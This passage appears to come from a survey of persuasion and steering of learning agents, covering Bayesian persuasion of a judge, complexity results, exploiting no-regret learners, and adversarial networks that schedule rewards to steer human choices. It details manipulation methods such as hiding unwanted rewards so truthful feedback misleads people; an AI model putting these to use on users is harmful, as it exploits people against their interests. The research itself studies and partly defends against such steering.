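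The prosecutor needs to know only the lowest posterior that produces a conviction, not why a judge is hard to convince. For example, a judge who moves 80% of the way behaves exactly like a Bayesian judge who convicts only at 0.55 or above. If the prosecutor is unsure which kind of judge will hear the case, the redesigned rule is usually safer. It produces convictions 54.5% of the time with either kind, while the original produces them 60% of the time with a fully Bayesian judge and never with the other. The original is better only if more than 91% of judges are fully Bayesian.

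The judge also has a reason to pretend, like the attackers in the previous section. If a judge who needs a posterior of 0.5 to convict acts as if the threshold were 0.9, the prosecutor has to offer evidence that strong. Convictions then fall to 33%, and nearly 97% of verdicts are correct.

Other departures from Bayes' rule help the prosecutor. In a model by the economist David Grether, a person raises the prior odds to one power and the strength of the evidence to another before multiplying them. Suppose a judge partly neglects how rare guilt is by taking the square root of the prior odds. This judge still acquits without evidence, but the prosecutor can give innocent defendants an incriminating result 65% of the time. The conviction rate rises to 76%, and only 54% of verdicts are correct, fewer than with no evidence.

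Whether under-reaction protects people and base-rate neglect exposes them depends on the persuasion problem. De Clippel and Zhang, whose work Cheng and colleagues summarize, proved that within a broad class of distorted updating rules, no two rules can be ranked the same way across all persuasion problems. For example, suppose the judge can also order probation, and does so at any belief in guilt from 0.5 to 0.9, while the leader wants probation for the guilty and acquittal for the innocent. A Bayesian judge would respond to clear proof of guilt with prison, so the leader has to group a few innocent defendants with the guilty, and gets the outcome it wants in 96.7% of cases. A judge who moves only 80% of the way to the Bayesian belief reaches 0.86 even on clear proof, and so orders probation. The leader can then reveal everything and get the outcome it wants every time.

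### When the best rule is hard to compute

When there are few states and actions, the best rule is easy to find. The leader never needs more signals than the follower has actions, because each signal can be a recommendation to take a particular action. The leader can then solve a single linear program for how often to recommend each action in each state, subject to the constraint that the follower does best by complying.

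The number of states can make this program enormous. If a shop sells 20 products and each may be poor, fair or good, there are 3²⁰ possible states, or about 3.5 billion. Dughmi and Xu (2015), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion*, examined three versions of the problem with one follower and many actions:

- **The actions' payoffs are independent and follow the same distribution.** A fast algorithm finds the best rule exactly. A simpler rule, which signals about each action separately, gets at least 63% of the best payoff.
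- **The payoffs are independent but follow different distributions.** Computing the leader's best expected payoff is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting all the solutions to any problem in NP. Dughmi and Xu left open whether a leader could still generate recommendations from the best rule without computing what it is worth.
- **The payoffs follow any distribution, and the leader can draw samples from it.** A fast algorithm comes within any chosen margin *ε* of the best payoff, if the follower will accept recommendations that cost it up to *ε*.

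They illustrate the first version with a financial adviser who wants good long-term returns for an investor who cares only about short-term ones. There are two stocks, each equally likely to be low, moderate or high. Only a moderate stock does well in the long term, but a high one pays more in the short term. With full information, the investor chooses a moderate stock a third of the time. The adviser does better by recommending the moderate stock when there is exactly one and recommending a stock at random otherwise. The investor does slightly better by following this advice than by ignoring it, and gets a moderate stock five-ninths of the time.

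The condition in the third version matters in practice. A judge who puts the probability of guilt at 0.499 would lose almost nothing by convicting, but a strict maximizer acquits. Dughmi and Xu proved that no fast method that relies on samples can come close to the best payoff without giving up some of the follower's incentive to comply. The limit exists because a modest number of samples reveals too little, so it would remain even if P equalled NP.

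Limiting communication can also make the problem hard. *Persuasion with Limited Communication* (2016) shows that if the leader can use only a limited number of signals, no fast algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best result unless P = NP.

### Persuading a crowd with one message

A leader who must send everyone the same message faces a harder problem. *Public Bayesian Persuasion* (Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti, 2020) gives an example with three voters and a candidate who needs two votes. The candidate's position is A, B or C with equal probability, and each voter likes a different one. A voter's payoff from voting for the candidate is 1 if they like the position and −1 if they don't, and their payoff from voting for the rival is −1/4.

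With no information, each voter expects a payoff of −1/3 from the candidate, so the candidate gets no votes. With full information, the candidate gets one vote. But the candidate wins every time if the campaign truthfully names one position the candidate does *not* hold. For example, if the campaign rules out A, the voters who like B and C each see a 50% chance that the candidate holds their position, so they expect a payoff of 0 and vote for the candidate.

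With many voters and positions, such a message is hard to find. Castiglioni and colleagues proved that even an approximate solution takes at least about *n*^(log *n*) steps for a problem of size *n*, even if voters tolerate small losses. This is called quasi-polynomial time, and it grows faster than any fixed power of *n* but much more slowly than 2ⁿ. They also gave an algorithm that roughly matches this bound when the leader's payoff is easy to optimize. Rubinstein had earlier found a similar bound for getting within a fixed distance of the leader's best payoff when the leader sends one public signal to two opponents in a zero-sum game.

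Both lower bounds assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is now known to be false. It held that any algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a formula built from three-term clauses can be satisfied, needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, where *n* is the number of variables and *c* is some fixed number above 0. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm whose running-time exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of *n*, and Anthropic released its own refutation. Lance Fortnow describes the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

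Most other hardness results for persuasion use different assumptions and are unaffected. For example, *On the Tractability of Public Persuasion with No Externalities* (2019) includes one for a leader who sends each follower a private message.

| Problem | Source | Assumption needed to rule out a fast algorithm | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| One follower, independent but different actions, exact value | Dughmi and Xu | Standard; weaker than the Exponential Time Hypothesis | Stands |
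| One follower, capped number of signals | *Persuasion with Limited Communication* | P ≠ NP | Stands |
| Many followers, private messages, near-optimal | *On the Tractability of Public Persuasion with No Externalities* | P ≠ NP | Stands |
| Many followers, one message, no tolerance for losses | Dughmi and Xu's 2017 paper, cited by Castiglioni and colleagues | P ≠ NP | Stands |
| Many followers, one message, small losses tolerated | Castiglioni and colleagues | Exponential Time Hypothesis | Lost its support |
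| Two opponents, one message, within a fixed distance of the best | Rubinstein | Exponential Time Hypothesis | Lost its support |
| Two opponents, one message, within a fixed percentage of the best | Rubinstein | P ≠ NP | Stands |
| Two opponents, leader lies about its rule | Rubinstein | P ≠ NP | Stands |

Bhaskar and co-authors independently reached a conclusion similar to Rubinstein's fixed-distance result by assuming that it is hard to find a large, fully connected group hidden in a random network. Rubinstein knew of no proof linking that assumption to the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

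The refutation does not by itself give us a fast persuasion algorithm. As Fortnow points out, a conclusion can be true even if the hypothesis behind it is false. The proofs turn logic problems into persuasion problems, not the other way around, so a faster algorithm for logic doesn't help with persuasion. OpenAI's algorithm reduces the exponent by a factor smaller than √(log *n*), and if no algorithm for 3-SAT is much faster than that, the old proofs still give nearly the same lower bounds.

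The new algorithm also has no practical use so far. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it just tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes every input that fits in a computer.

These results offer little protection to users of an app. The app can send each person a different message. If its revenue is a sum over users and one user's choice doesn't affect another's payoff, the app faces a separate problem for each person, often with only a few actions.

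### A follower who learns from experience

The judge knew the prosecutor's rule, but most people have to learn from experience which signals to trust. Tao Lin and Yiling Chen studied this case in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (2024). In their model, the game repeats for *T* rounds, the leader doesn't commit to a rule, and the follower uses a learning algorithm instead of Bayes' rule.

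They measure the follower's learning by its regret, the total payoff it lost by not giving the best fixed response to each signal. Swap regret is a stricter measure. It also counts what the follower could have gained by replacing one action with another every time it took that action after a given signal. Let *U*\* be the leader's best payoff with commitment and a Bayesian follower, which is 0.6 for the prosecutor. Lin and Chen proved two bounds:

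- If the follower's regret is at most Reg(*T*), the leader can guarantee an average payoff of at least *U*\* minus a constant times √(Reg(*T*)/*T*).
- If the follower's swap regret is at most SReg(*T*), the leader can earn an average of at most *U*\* plus a constant times SReg(*T*)/*T*.

The prosecutor example shows where the square root comes from. Suppose the judge's regret averages 0.01 per case. Evidence that leaves the judge indifferent guarantees no convictions, because the judge can acquit every time without regret. If the prosecutor instead aims for a posterior of 0.57, the incriminating result occurs in 52.6% of cases, and each acquittal after it adds 0.14 to the judge's regret on average. The judge can make such acquittals in at most 0.01/0.14, or about 7%, of all cases, so the conviction rate is at least 45%. A higher posterior would prevent more of these acquittals but make the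 incriminating result rarer. Balancing these two losses produces the square root. If regret falls a hundredfold, to 0.0001, the prosecutor can guarantee about 58.5%, and the shortfall from 60% is only about ten times smaller.

The upper bound is simpler to derive. If the judge's average swap regret is 0.01, the judge would gain at most 0.01 per case by replacing every conviction with an acquittal. Convictions of innocent people can therefore exceed convictions of guilty people by at most one percentage point. At most 30% of defendants are guilty and convicted, so at most 31% are innocent and convicted, and the judge convicts at most 61% of defendants in total.

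The upper bound requires low swap regret, not just low ordinary regret. Lin and Chen showed that some common learning algorithms keep ordinary regret low but still let the leader earn well above *U*\*.

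## Steering a learner over many rounds

When a follower learns from experience, each of the leader's moves earns a payoff now and changes what the follower will do later. A leader who plans ahead can therefore accept a low payoff early to collect a higher one afterwards, as a shop does with an introductory discount.

In the standard model, a leader and a follower play the same game for *T* rounds. They choose at the same time in each round, and the follower then learns what each of its actions would have earned. The leader knows both payoff tables and the follower's learning rule. Real operators rarely know this much, so they cannot achieve anything that this leader cannot.

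### A follower who uses multiplicative weights

One of the most common learning rules is multiplicative weights, also known as Hedge. The follower keeps a running total *r*(*b*) of what each action *b* would have earned so far, and chooses *b* with probability

exp(*ηr*(*b*)) / Σ exp(*ηr*(*b*′)),

where the sum runs over all its actions. This is the quantal response formula from the security games, with past totals in place of expected payoffs. The learning rate *η* determines how strongly the follower reacts to each new payoff.

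In the small game from the first section, the follower earns 1 for answering Up with Left or Down with Right, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the leader plays Down, Down, Up, and *η* is about 0.69, so that each extra point doubles an action's weight.

| Round | Total for Left | Total for Right | Chance of Right | Leader's move | Leader's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% | Down | 2.00 |
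| 2 | 0 | 1 | 67% | Down | 2.33 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 80% | Up | 3.60 |

Playing Down teaches the follower to choose Right, and the leader then profits by playing Up. In round 3, the leader earns more than the game's Stackelberg value of 3.5. But playing Up also adds a point to Left's total, so the follower's chance of choosing Right falls back to 67%. The leader's average over the three rounds is only 2.64.

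### Regret and swap regret

A follower's regret is the gap between what its best single action would have earned over the whole game and what the follower did earn:

max over *b* of Σₜ *f*(*xₜ*, *b*) − Σₜ *f*(*xₜ*, *bₜ*),

where *xₜ* and *bₜ* are the two sides' moves in round *t*. In the three rounds above, always playing Right would have earned 2, and the follower earned 1.37 on average, so its regret is 0.63. A no-regret learner is one whose regret per round shrinks to zero as the game gets longer, whatever the leader does. Multiplicative weights has this property if the follower uses a suitably smaller *η* in longer games.

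Swap regret, the stricter measure from the section on persuasion, allows a separate replacement *π*(*b*) for each action *b*:

max over *π* of Σₜ *f*(*xₜ*, *π*(*bₜ*)) − Σₜ *f*(*xₜ*, *bₜ*).

Many standard rules, including multiplicative weights, are also mean-based, a property that a leader can exploit. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) introduced the term for learners that rarely play an action whose total payoff is well behind another's. Formally, if an action's total trails another's by more than *γT*, the follower plays the trailing action with probability at most *γ*, where *γ* goes to zero as *T* grows.

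### What a leader can get cheaply

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) proved in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that a leader can get arbitrarily close to the Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner, even without knowing its learning rule. This holds if the follower has no redundant action, meaning one for which some mix of the other actions always does at least as well.

The leader only has to repeat a slightly cautious version of its best one-shot commitment, which it can find with the linear programs described for airport patrols. In the small game, the leader plays Up 45% of the time, which makes Right better for the follower by 0.1 per round. A follower whose regret averages 0.001 per round can then play Left in at most 1% of rounds, so the leader averages at least 3.43.

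The guarantee is weaker with several followers. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners in which the leader gets less than the Stackelberg value. In this setting, the leader can secure only a version of that value in which the followers' responses may be correlated.

Deng and colleagues also proved that the leader can't get noticeably more than the Stackelberg value against a follower with no swap regret. If we group the rounds by the follower's action, the action in each group must be close to a best response to the leader's average play in that group, or the follower would gain by replacing it. Each group is therefore worth no more to the leader than a one-shot commitment. The same limit applies to any no-regret learner if the game is zero-sum or the follower has only two actions, so the leader in the small game can't average more than about 3.5 in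 the long run.

Low ordinary regret doesn't generally give this protection. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows that if a learning rule can suffer swap regret *R*, then in some game a leader can earn *R*/2 more than its Stackelberg value summed over all rounds.

### Beating the Stackelberg value

Deng and colleagues give an example with three follower actions. In this version, each cell again shows the leader's payoff, then the follower's.

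| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader wants the outcome Bottom and Right. But if it commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the follower prefers Middle. If it commits to playing Bottom half the time or less, it earns at most 0 on average. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

Now suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the follower always plays the action with the highest total so far. The leader plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500.

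| Rounds | Leader | Follower | Leader's payoff | Follower's totals at the end (Left, Middle, Right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 0 | 50, −500, 0 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0 | 0, −450, 0 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | 900 | −450, 0, 0 |

The leader averages 0.9 per round. Middle does so badly in the first half that the follower avoids it for the rest of the game, even though it is the best reply to Bottom. In a long game, the same plan works against any mean-based learner.

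The follower's regret is zero, because it earned nothing overall and no single action played in every round would have earned more. Its swap regret is 450, because Middle would have earned 1 in each of the 450 rounds when it played Right. A follower who keeps records can find signs of this kind of steering by checking, for each of its actions, whether another would have done better in the same rounds. Totals for the whole game would show nothing wrong. High swap regret doesn't prove that anyone steered the follower deliberately, though, since conditions can also change by chance.

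### Luring a buyer

Braverman and colleagues had earlier found this effect in sales. In their example, a seller offers one item per round to a buyer who values it at 1/4 with probability 1/2, at 1/2 with probability 1/4, and at 1 with probability 1/4. The best fixed price earns the seller an average of 1/4 per round, or 300 over 1,200 rounds.

The seller can do better by giving the item away for 600 rounds and then charging 1. The buyer keeps separate totals for each value:

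- With a value of 1, the buyer never loses by buying, so it always buys.
- With a value of 1/2, the buyer gains 1/2 per round in the free half and loses 1/2 per round afterwards. Its total for buying reaches zero only at the end, so it also buys throughout.
- With a value of 1/4, the buyer's total runs out after 200 rounds at the high price, and it stops.

The seller earns 200 in those 200 rounds and another 200 in the last 400 rounds, when the buyer buys half the time. The total of 400 is a third more than the seller would earn from the best fixed price. With more options and careful timing, a seller can collect nearly the buyer's whole value, which is 600 here. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends this to several mean-based buyers and a seller who doesn't need to know their exact learning rules.

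The scheme works only if the buyer is willing to bid more than the item is worth to it. If the buyer never does, the seller can still earn 350 by refusing bids below 1/2 for the first third of the game and then accepting bids of 1/4. A buyer who values the item at 1 keeps bidding 1/2 after the seller starts accepting 1/4, because the higher bid has earned more over the past rounds.

Braverman and colleagues also describe a learning rule that removes the seller's advantage. The buyer compares its results with how it would have done by acting as if its value were lower. In the example, a buyer with a value of 1/2 would notice that it does better by acting as it would with a value of 1/4, because it would then stop buying earlier. Against this rule, any gain the seller makes over the best fixed price shrinks toward zero per round as the number of rounds grows. Continuing to overpay looks foolish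 to someone who knows the seller's plan, but the buyer can't tell whether the high prices will last.

### The best plan is hard to compute

Both examples use plans that people worked out by hand. For the general problem, Deng and colleagues represent the follower's running totals as a point in space. Each leader move pushes the point in a known direction, and the follower's action depends on which region the point is in. Deng and colleagues left open how to find the most profitable path for the leader.

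*Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman, 2025) proved that, unless P = NP, no algorithm that runs in time polynomial in *T* can always come within about *cT* of the leader's best total payoff, for some fixed *c* above 0. This holds even against a follower who uses multiplicative weights. An earlier result ruled out only guarantees of coming within a constant of the best total, a gap that is negligible per round over many rounds. It also concerned a follower who always plays the action with the highest total payoff so far, which is not a no-regret strategy.

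The proof starts from a version of the travelling-salesman problem. Every pair of cities has a road worth 1 or 2, and the task is to find the most valuable round trip that visits each city once. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee more than about 1,067/1,068 of the best value. Assos and colleagues turn this problem into a game as follows:

1. The leader's moves are one-way roads between cities. The follower can also choose a road, or one of two alarms at each city, one for arrivals and one for departures.
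2. Each time the leader plays a road, the follower's total for that road rises by 1. After about *k* rounds, the follower plays it too.
3. The leader then switches to a road that starts where the last one ended. It earns the value of the old road in every round until the follower switches as well.
4. Each alarm starts at −*k* and gains 2 whenever the leader enters or leaves its city. If the leader does this many more than *k* times, the alarm overtakes every road, and the leader earns almost nothing from then on.

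The leader therefore does best by playing each road of a round trip for about *k* rounds, and its payoff is about *k* times the trip's value. A nearly optimal plan would give a nearly optimal trip. In this version, some of the follower's actions begin with a head start or a handicap. A second construction removes these initial differences and adds a move that the leader must first use to create them.

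The proof establishes only a small loss. In the version with head starts, it rules out any fast algorithm that guarantees more than 1,069/1,070 of the best payoff, so one that always achieved 99.9% would not contradict it.

### Activate, then harvest

In one-shot games, randomizing makes the leader's problem easy to solve with linear programs. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) proves that randomizing doesn't make the problem easy in repeated games. Unless P = NP, a polynomial-time leader that may randomize in every round still can't always come within a fixed loss per round of the best non-random sequence of actions. The result covers every follower whose probabilities follow a fixed rule and whose mean-based threshold *γT* grows slowly enough, including multiplicative weights at a wide range of learning rates.

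Their game comes from the Independent Set problem, which is to find the largest set of points in a network with no two directly linked. For a network with *N* points, the leader can play a setup move, or it can activate or harvest any point. The follower has a neutral action that always pays 0, a "reward" action and a local alarm for each point, and an alarm for each link. The leader earns 1 when it harvests a point while the follower plays that point's reward action, and nothing otherwise. The follower's payoffs are:

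| Leader's move | Reward action | Local alarm | Link alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup | −1/*N* | −3/(2*N*) | −3/(2*N*) |
| Activate a point | +1 for that point | +1 for that point | +1 for each of its links |
| Harvest a point | −1 for that point | 0 | 0 |

In a row of three points, A–B–C, the largest independent set is A and C. The leader first spends 300 rounds on setup, bringing every reward action to −100 and every alarm to −150. It then activates A for 150 rounds, which raises A's reward action to 50 and both its local alarm and the A–B alarm to 0. The follower now plays A's reward action, and the leader harvests A for 50 rounds, earning about 50 before the action's total returns to zero. Activating A for longer wouldn't help, because it would raise the local alarm just as fast.

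The leader can do the same with C and earn about another 50. If it tried B instead, 150 rounds of activation would raise B's reward action to 50 but the A–B alarm to 150, so the follower would play the alarm. The leader can therefore profit this way only from points with no links between them.

The hard part of the proof is ruling out clever mixtures of these moves. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis look for points that the leader has activated heavily while activating their neighbours little. They show that such points form an independent set as long as the amount of setup has grown by less than half in the meantime, and that the leader's payoff is at most roughly proportional to the size of the largest set found this way. A nearly optimal plan would therefore reveal a large independent set, and it is NP-hard even to distinguish networks that have a large independent set from networks that have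 only much smaller ones.

### Cases with fast algorithms

Zero-sum games are much easier. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that the leader can play whichever action does best against the follower's current probabilities. This earns at least the game's value in every round, and the follower's regret limits how far any plan can exceed that value. Against a no-regret learner, this strategy's average shortfall from the best plan therefore approaches zero as the game gets longer.

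Researchers have found fast methods for several other cases:

- The follower has no swap regret, so repeating a one-shot commitment is nearly optimal.
- The leader is selling to mean-based buyers, or is setting a contract or choosing what information to reveal to a learning follower.
- The follower remembers only a small, fixed amount.
- The leader can move the follower's behaviour to any nearby point in one round, and its own payoff depends on that behaviour in a simple, convex way. Brown, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2024), in *Online Stackelberg Optimization via Nonlinear Control*, show how such a leader can do nearly as well as by holding the follower at the best fixed point. They apply the method to pricing and to recommendations for users whose preferences change with what they choose.

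Many commercial uses resemble these cases more than they resemble the travelling-salesman game.

### What the hardness protects

The hardness results limit only what a leader can gain beyond what it gets from strategies it can already compute. In the small game, no other strategy gains more. In the game with Top and Bottom, the extra gain is large, but a plan with one switch achieves it.

The theorem gives more protection in the harvesting game. A fixed commitment earns at most 1/(2*N* + 4) per round, which shrinks towards zero as the network grows. A plan that harvests a large independent set can earn an amount per round that does not shrink, so almost all of its payoff comes from planning across rounds. But the theorem describes only the worst case, and the leader can still harvest any independent set it finds.

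The hard games are also very long, and their size grows with the number of rounds. With *N* points, the game in Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis's proof lasts more than 6*N*⁴ rounds. For 100 points, that is over 600 million rounds, more choices than anyone makes in an app. Assos and colleagues suggested that assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis might allow their result to be extended to games that are smaller relative to their length. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted that hypothesis in October 2026 (see the section on persuasion), so such a proof would need a different assumption.

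Both constructions also depend on exact payoffs. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis leave open whether small random changes to the payoffs would make the problem easy. A person using an app therefore can't count on computational hardness for protection.

### When the leader doesn't know the follower's payoffs

A leader that doesn't know the follower's payoffs may be unable to get even the Stackelberg value. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) describes two games in which the leader's payoffs are the same and the follower's differ. Whatever strategy the leader uses, there is some no-regret learner against which the leader gets less than the Stackelberg value in one of the two games, by a fixed amount per round. This result doesn't assume P ≠ NP. The leader could steer this learner if the leader knew which game they were playing, but the learner's behaviour may not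 reveal that in time.

The leader can succeed if it knows something about how the follower learns. Suppose the follower has two actions and, as in multiplicative weights, always shifts towards the one that did better against the leader's latest move. The leader can then test a mix of its own moves, see which way the follower shifts, and halve the range that could contain the indifference point, the mix against which both actions do equally well. Ten tests locate this point to within 0.001.

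In the first section, a leader who misjudged one payoff as 1 instead of 1.1 played an even mix and earned 1.5. With this search, the leader would find that the follower becomes indifferent when Up is played about 47.6% of the time, and could then play Up 47% of the time and earn 3.47. Zhang and colleagues use the same caution in general. Their leader first estimates the follower's payoffs, then commits to a mix that stays a safe distance from any point where the follower would switch actions.

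A leader who knows the full update rule can infer payoffs from changes in the follower's probabilities. If *η* is 0.69 and the odds go from even to two to one in favour of Right after the leader plays Down once, then the follower's payoff against Down must be 1 higher for Right than for Left. The leader in the model sees these probabilities directly, but a platform sees only clicks and would need many of them to estimate the same change.

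Mean-based learners are slow to reveal their payoffs because they give old rounds as much weight as new ones. If a leader has played Up in 20% of 1,000 rounds and wants to see the response to an average of 60%, it must play Up in all of the next 1,000 rounds. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) describes games in which finding the Stackelberg strategy takes exponential time against a mean-based learner but only polynomial time against any learner with no swap regret, even though learners with no swap regret are harder to exploit.

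In *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent*, Ananthakrishnan, Dagan and Yang (2025) avoid these long shifts by changing the average a little at a time. Under some conditions on the payoffs, their method finds a commitment that no small change would improve much. The time it needs grows polynomially with the size of the game but exponentially with the accuracy the leader requires, and they prove that the exponential growth is unavoidable. In general, this commitment may be far from the best one, but in security games like the airport patrols it is just as good.

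### How far people resemble these learners

The best field evidence in this literature comes from advertising auctions. Braverman and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Nekipelov and co-authors of bidders on the search engine Bing. For most bidders, the researchers found some value per click at which their bidding would have had no regret. The test is lenient because the researchers chose each bidder's value to fit the behaviour. The test also doesn't show whether the bidders were mean-based or had low swap regret, which determines whether a seller could exploit them. Some advertisers leave bidding to software, which may follow one of these rules exactly.

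People without such software can have high regret for a long time. In the network-attack experiment described earlier, participants who faced a fixed random defence for 50 rounds earned only a little more than half of the best expected score. A leader can't rely on the cautious commitment's guarantee when the follower is still making so many mistakes.

The buyer's memory may matter even more. A mean-based buyer remembers the free rounds forever, and the lure depends on this. Suppose the buyer in the sales example considers only the last 100 rounds, and the high price is just under 1, so a buyer with a value of 1 still gains a little. After the price rises, the buyer stops buying after about 50 rounds when its value is 1/2 and after about 25 when its value is 1/4. The seller earns about 175 instead of the planned 400, a model gap of 225. The best fixed price would have earned 300.

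## Reward schedules that steer repeated choices

The leader in the last section knew exactly how the follower learned, but an operator who steers people with rewards has at best a model of them learned from data. Several research teams have tried this on real people, and most used the same small task, so their results are easy to compare.

### The task

Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, set out a task in which a participant chooses between two options 100 times and learns after each choice whether it earned a one-cent reward. The screen never shows what the other option would have paid. The designer decides which choices carry a reward, but must assign exactly 25 rewards to each option over the session. The designer's goal is to make people choose one of the options, the target, as often as possible.

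The 25-reward rule prevents the designer from rewarding the target every time and the other option never. Under the rule, someone who always chooses the target earns 25 cents, the same as someone who always chooses the other option, so the natural baseline is that people choose the target 50% of the time.

The rule also removes the protection that low regret gave followers in the last section. A participant's regret here is 25 minus the number of rewards they won. Someone who chose the target all 100 times would have no regret, and the designer would have fully achieved its goal. How far a designer can steer people depends entirely on how those people react to the rewards they see.

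There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ ways to place the rewards in advance, too many to check them all, but a designer with a model of the follower can search for a good placement.

### Planning for the right follower and the wrong one

Dan and Loewenstein first tried this on a simulated follower that used Q-learning, a standard model of learning from rewards. A Q-learner keeps an estimate of what each option pays. After each choice, it updates the estimate for the option it chose:

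new estimate = old estimate + *α* × (reward − old estimate),

where the reward is 1 or 0 and *α* is the learning rate. If *α* is 0.2 and the estimate is 0.5, a reward raises it to 0.6 and a miss lowers it to 0.4. The learner then chooses the option with the higher estimate more often. Unlike the learners in the last section, it finds out nothing about the option it passed up.

The intuitive schedule in the table puts all the target's rewards at the start and all the other option's rewards at the end. CATIE is a rival model of human choice, described below.

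| Schedule | Target choices, schedule fixed in advance | Target choices, schedule adapts to each choice |
|---|---|---|
| Intuitive | 55% | not tested |
| Optimized for Q-learning | 64% | 70% |
| Optimized for CATIE | 53% | 52% |

Reward schedules optimized against the wrong model did worse than schedules based on common sense. Adapting to the follower's choices added 6 points, but only when the model was right.

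### Training a network to steer people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, replaced the hand-written model with one learned from data. Their method has four steps:

1. **Fit the follower.** They trained a recurrent neural network, which carries a running summary of the past from one step to the next, on the choices of 484 people who had done the task without an adversary. The network sees the last choice and its outcome and predicts the next choice.
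2. **Freeze it.** The network stops changing and serves as the learned follower.
3. **Train an adversary.** A second network decides before each choice which options will carry a reward. It sees the learned follower's internal summary, the predicted chance of each choice, the trial number and how many rewards it has used. It gets a point whenever the follower picks the target, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to collect as many points as possible over the whole session.
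4. **Test it on new people.** The learned follower no longer makes choices. It takes in each person's real choices and keeps its summary up to date, and the adversary uses that summary to decide where the next rewards go.

Training the adversary directly on people would have taken far too many sessions. With a learned follower, it could train for hundreds of thousands of steps without human participants.

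The adversary got the learned follower to choose the target 76.4% of the time. It got 157 new participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to choose the target 70% of the time, a model gap of 6.4 points. Measured from the 50% baseline, its effect on people was about three quarters of its effect in simulation.

Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the people who supplied the training data may have differed from those in the test. How they selected the adversary may also have contributed. They trained 18 versions, scored each at nine stages of training, and kept the one that did best against the learned follower. This method favours any version that happens to exploit the follower's mistakes.

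### Hiding the unwanted rewards

The adversary's main difficulty is that it has to place 25 rewards on the option it wants people to avoid. It places them when the learned follower is very likely to choose the other option, the target, so the person probably won't collect them. Dezfouli and colleagues call this "burning" a reward.

Suppose a person chooses the target in 70 of 100 trials (the numbers here are invented). The adversary puts the target's 25 rewards on trials where the person has an 80% chance of choosing the target, and the other option's 25 rewards on trials where that chance is 90%. On average, the person finds 20 of the target's rewards and 2.5 of the other option's.

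| | Times chosen | Rewards found | Apparent success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 70 | 20 | 29% |
| Other option | 30 | 2.5 | 8% |

The two options have the same number of rewards, but the target option looks more than three times as good. All the feedback is true, as in the prosecutor's investigation. The person would need a record of the rewards they missed to notice the trick.

In simulated sessions, the adversary also opened with an unbroken run of rewards on the target, then gave them less often to save some for later. When the follower chose the other option, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often. One simulated follower tended to return to the target right after trying the other option and getting no reward. The adversary placed a reward on the other option for that next choice, when the follower had probably gone back to the target.

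It used a different schedule for Q-learners. For the first half of the session, it assigned a few rewards to the target and none to the other option, which was enough to keep the chance of a target choice at 70 to 80%. Near the end, it assigned the other option's rewards while rewarding the target more often to cancel their effect.

### How much depends on the model

Because Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary for Q-learners, they could test each adversary on the follower it was not built for.

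| Adversary built for | Tested on | Target choices |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learners | Learned model of Q-learners | 73.8% |
| Q-learners | Actual Q-learners | 73.4% |
| Q-learners | Learned model of people | 58.1% |
| People | Learned model of people | 76.4% |
| People | New people | 70% |
| People | Learned model of Q-learners | 55.2% |

The model gap was only 0.4 points when the follower was a Q-learner, a simple algorithm, and the data came from 1,000 simulated learners. With human followers, who are more complicated and differ from one another, the gap was 16 times as large.

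An adversary loses far more of its effect by using the wrong model of its follower than by using an imperfect one. Against the learned model of people, the adversary built for Q-learners had less than a third of the effect of the one built for that model. Both mismatched tests used simulated followers, so they don't show how the Q-learning adversary would have done with real participants, but they do show that the two followers have different weaknesses. A platform that assumed its users were Q-learners could compute a plan that was excellent for Q-learners but had little effect on its users.

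### Provoking errors and building trust

Dezfouli and colleagues applied the same method to two other tasks. In the go/no-go task, participants press the space bar when they see a common "go" shape and hold back when they see a rare "no-go" shape. Of 350 trials, 10% are no-go. The adversary could change the order of the trials but not that share, and it received no information about the person's responses.

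The data used to fit the learned follower came from 770 people who saw the no-go shapes in random order. When the adversary chose the order, 139 new participants made an average of 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 in the random group. The analysis includes only people who made fewer than 32 errors, so it doesn't show how the adversary's order affects the least attentive participants.

People in the random group had made more no-go errors as the session went on, and the adversary moved more of the no-go shapes toward the end. It couldn't move them all there, because people who see many no-go shapes in a row become alert to them. Reordering alone, with the same plan for everyone, produced the extra 2.2 errors, a 23% increase.

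The third task was a trust game. In each of its ten rounds, the participant received 20 units and invested some of them. The experimenter tripled the investment and passed it to a trustee, who returned 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of it. The adversary played the trustee. Dezfouli and colleagues fitted the learned follower to data from 232 people who had played with random repayments. These people generally invested more after a generous repayment.

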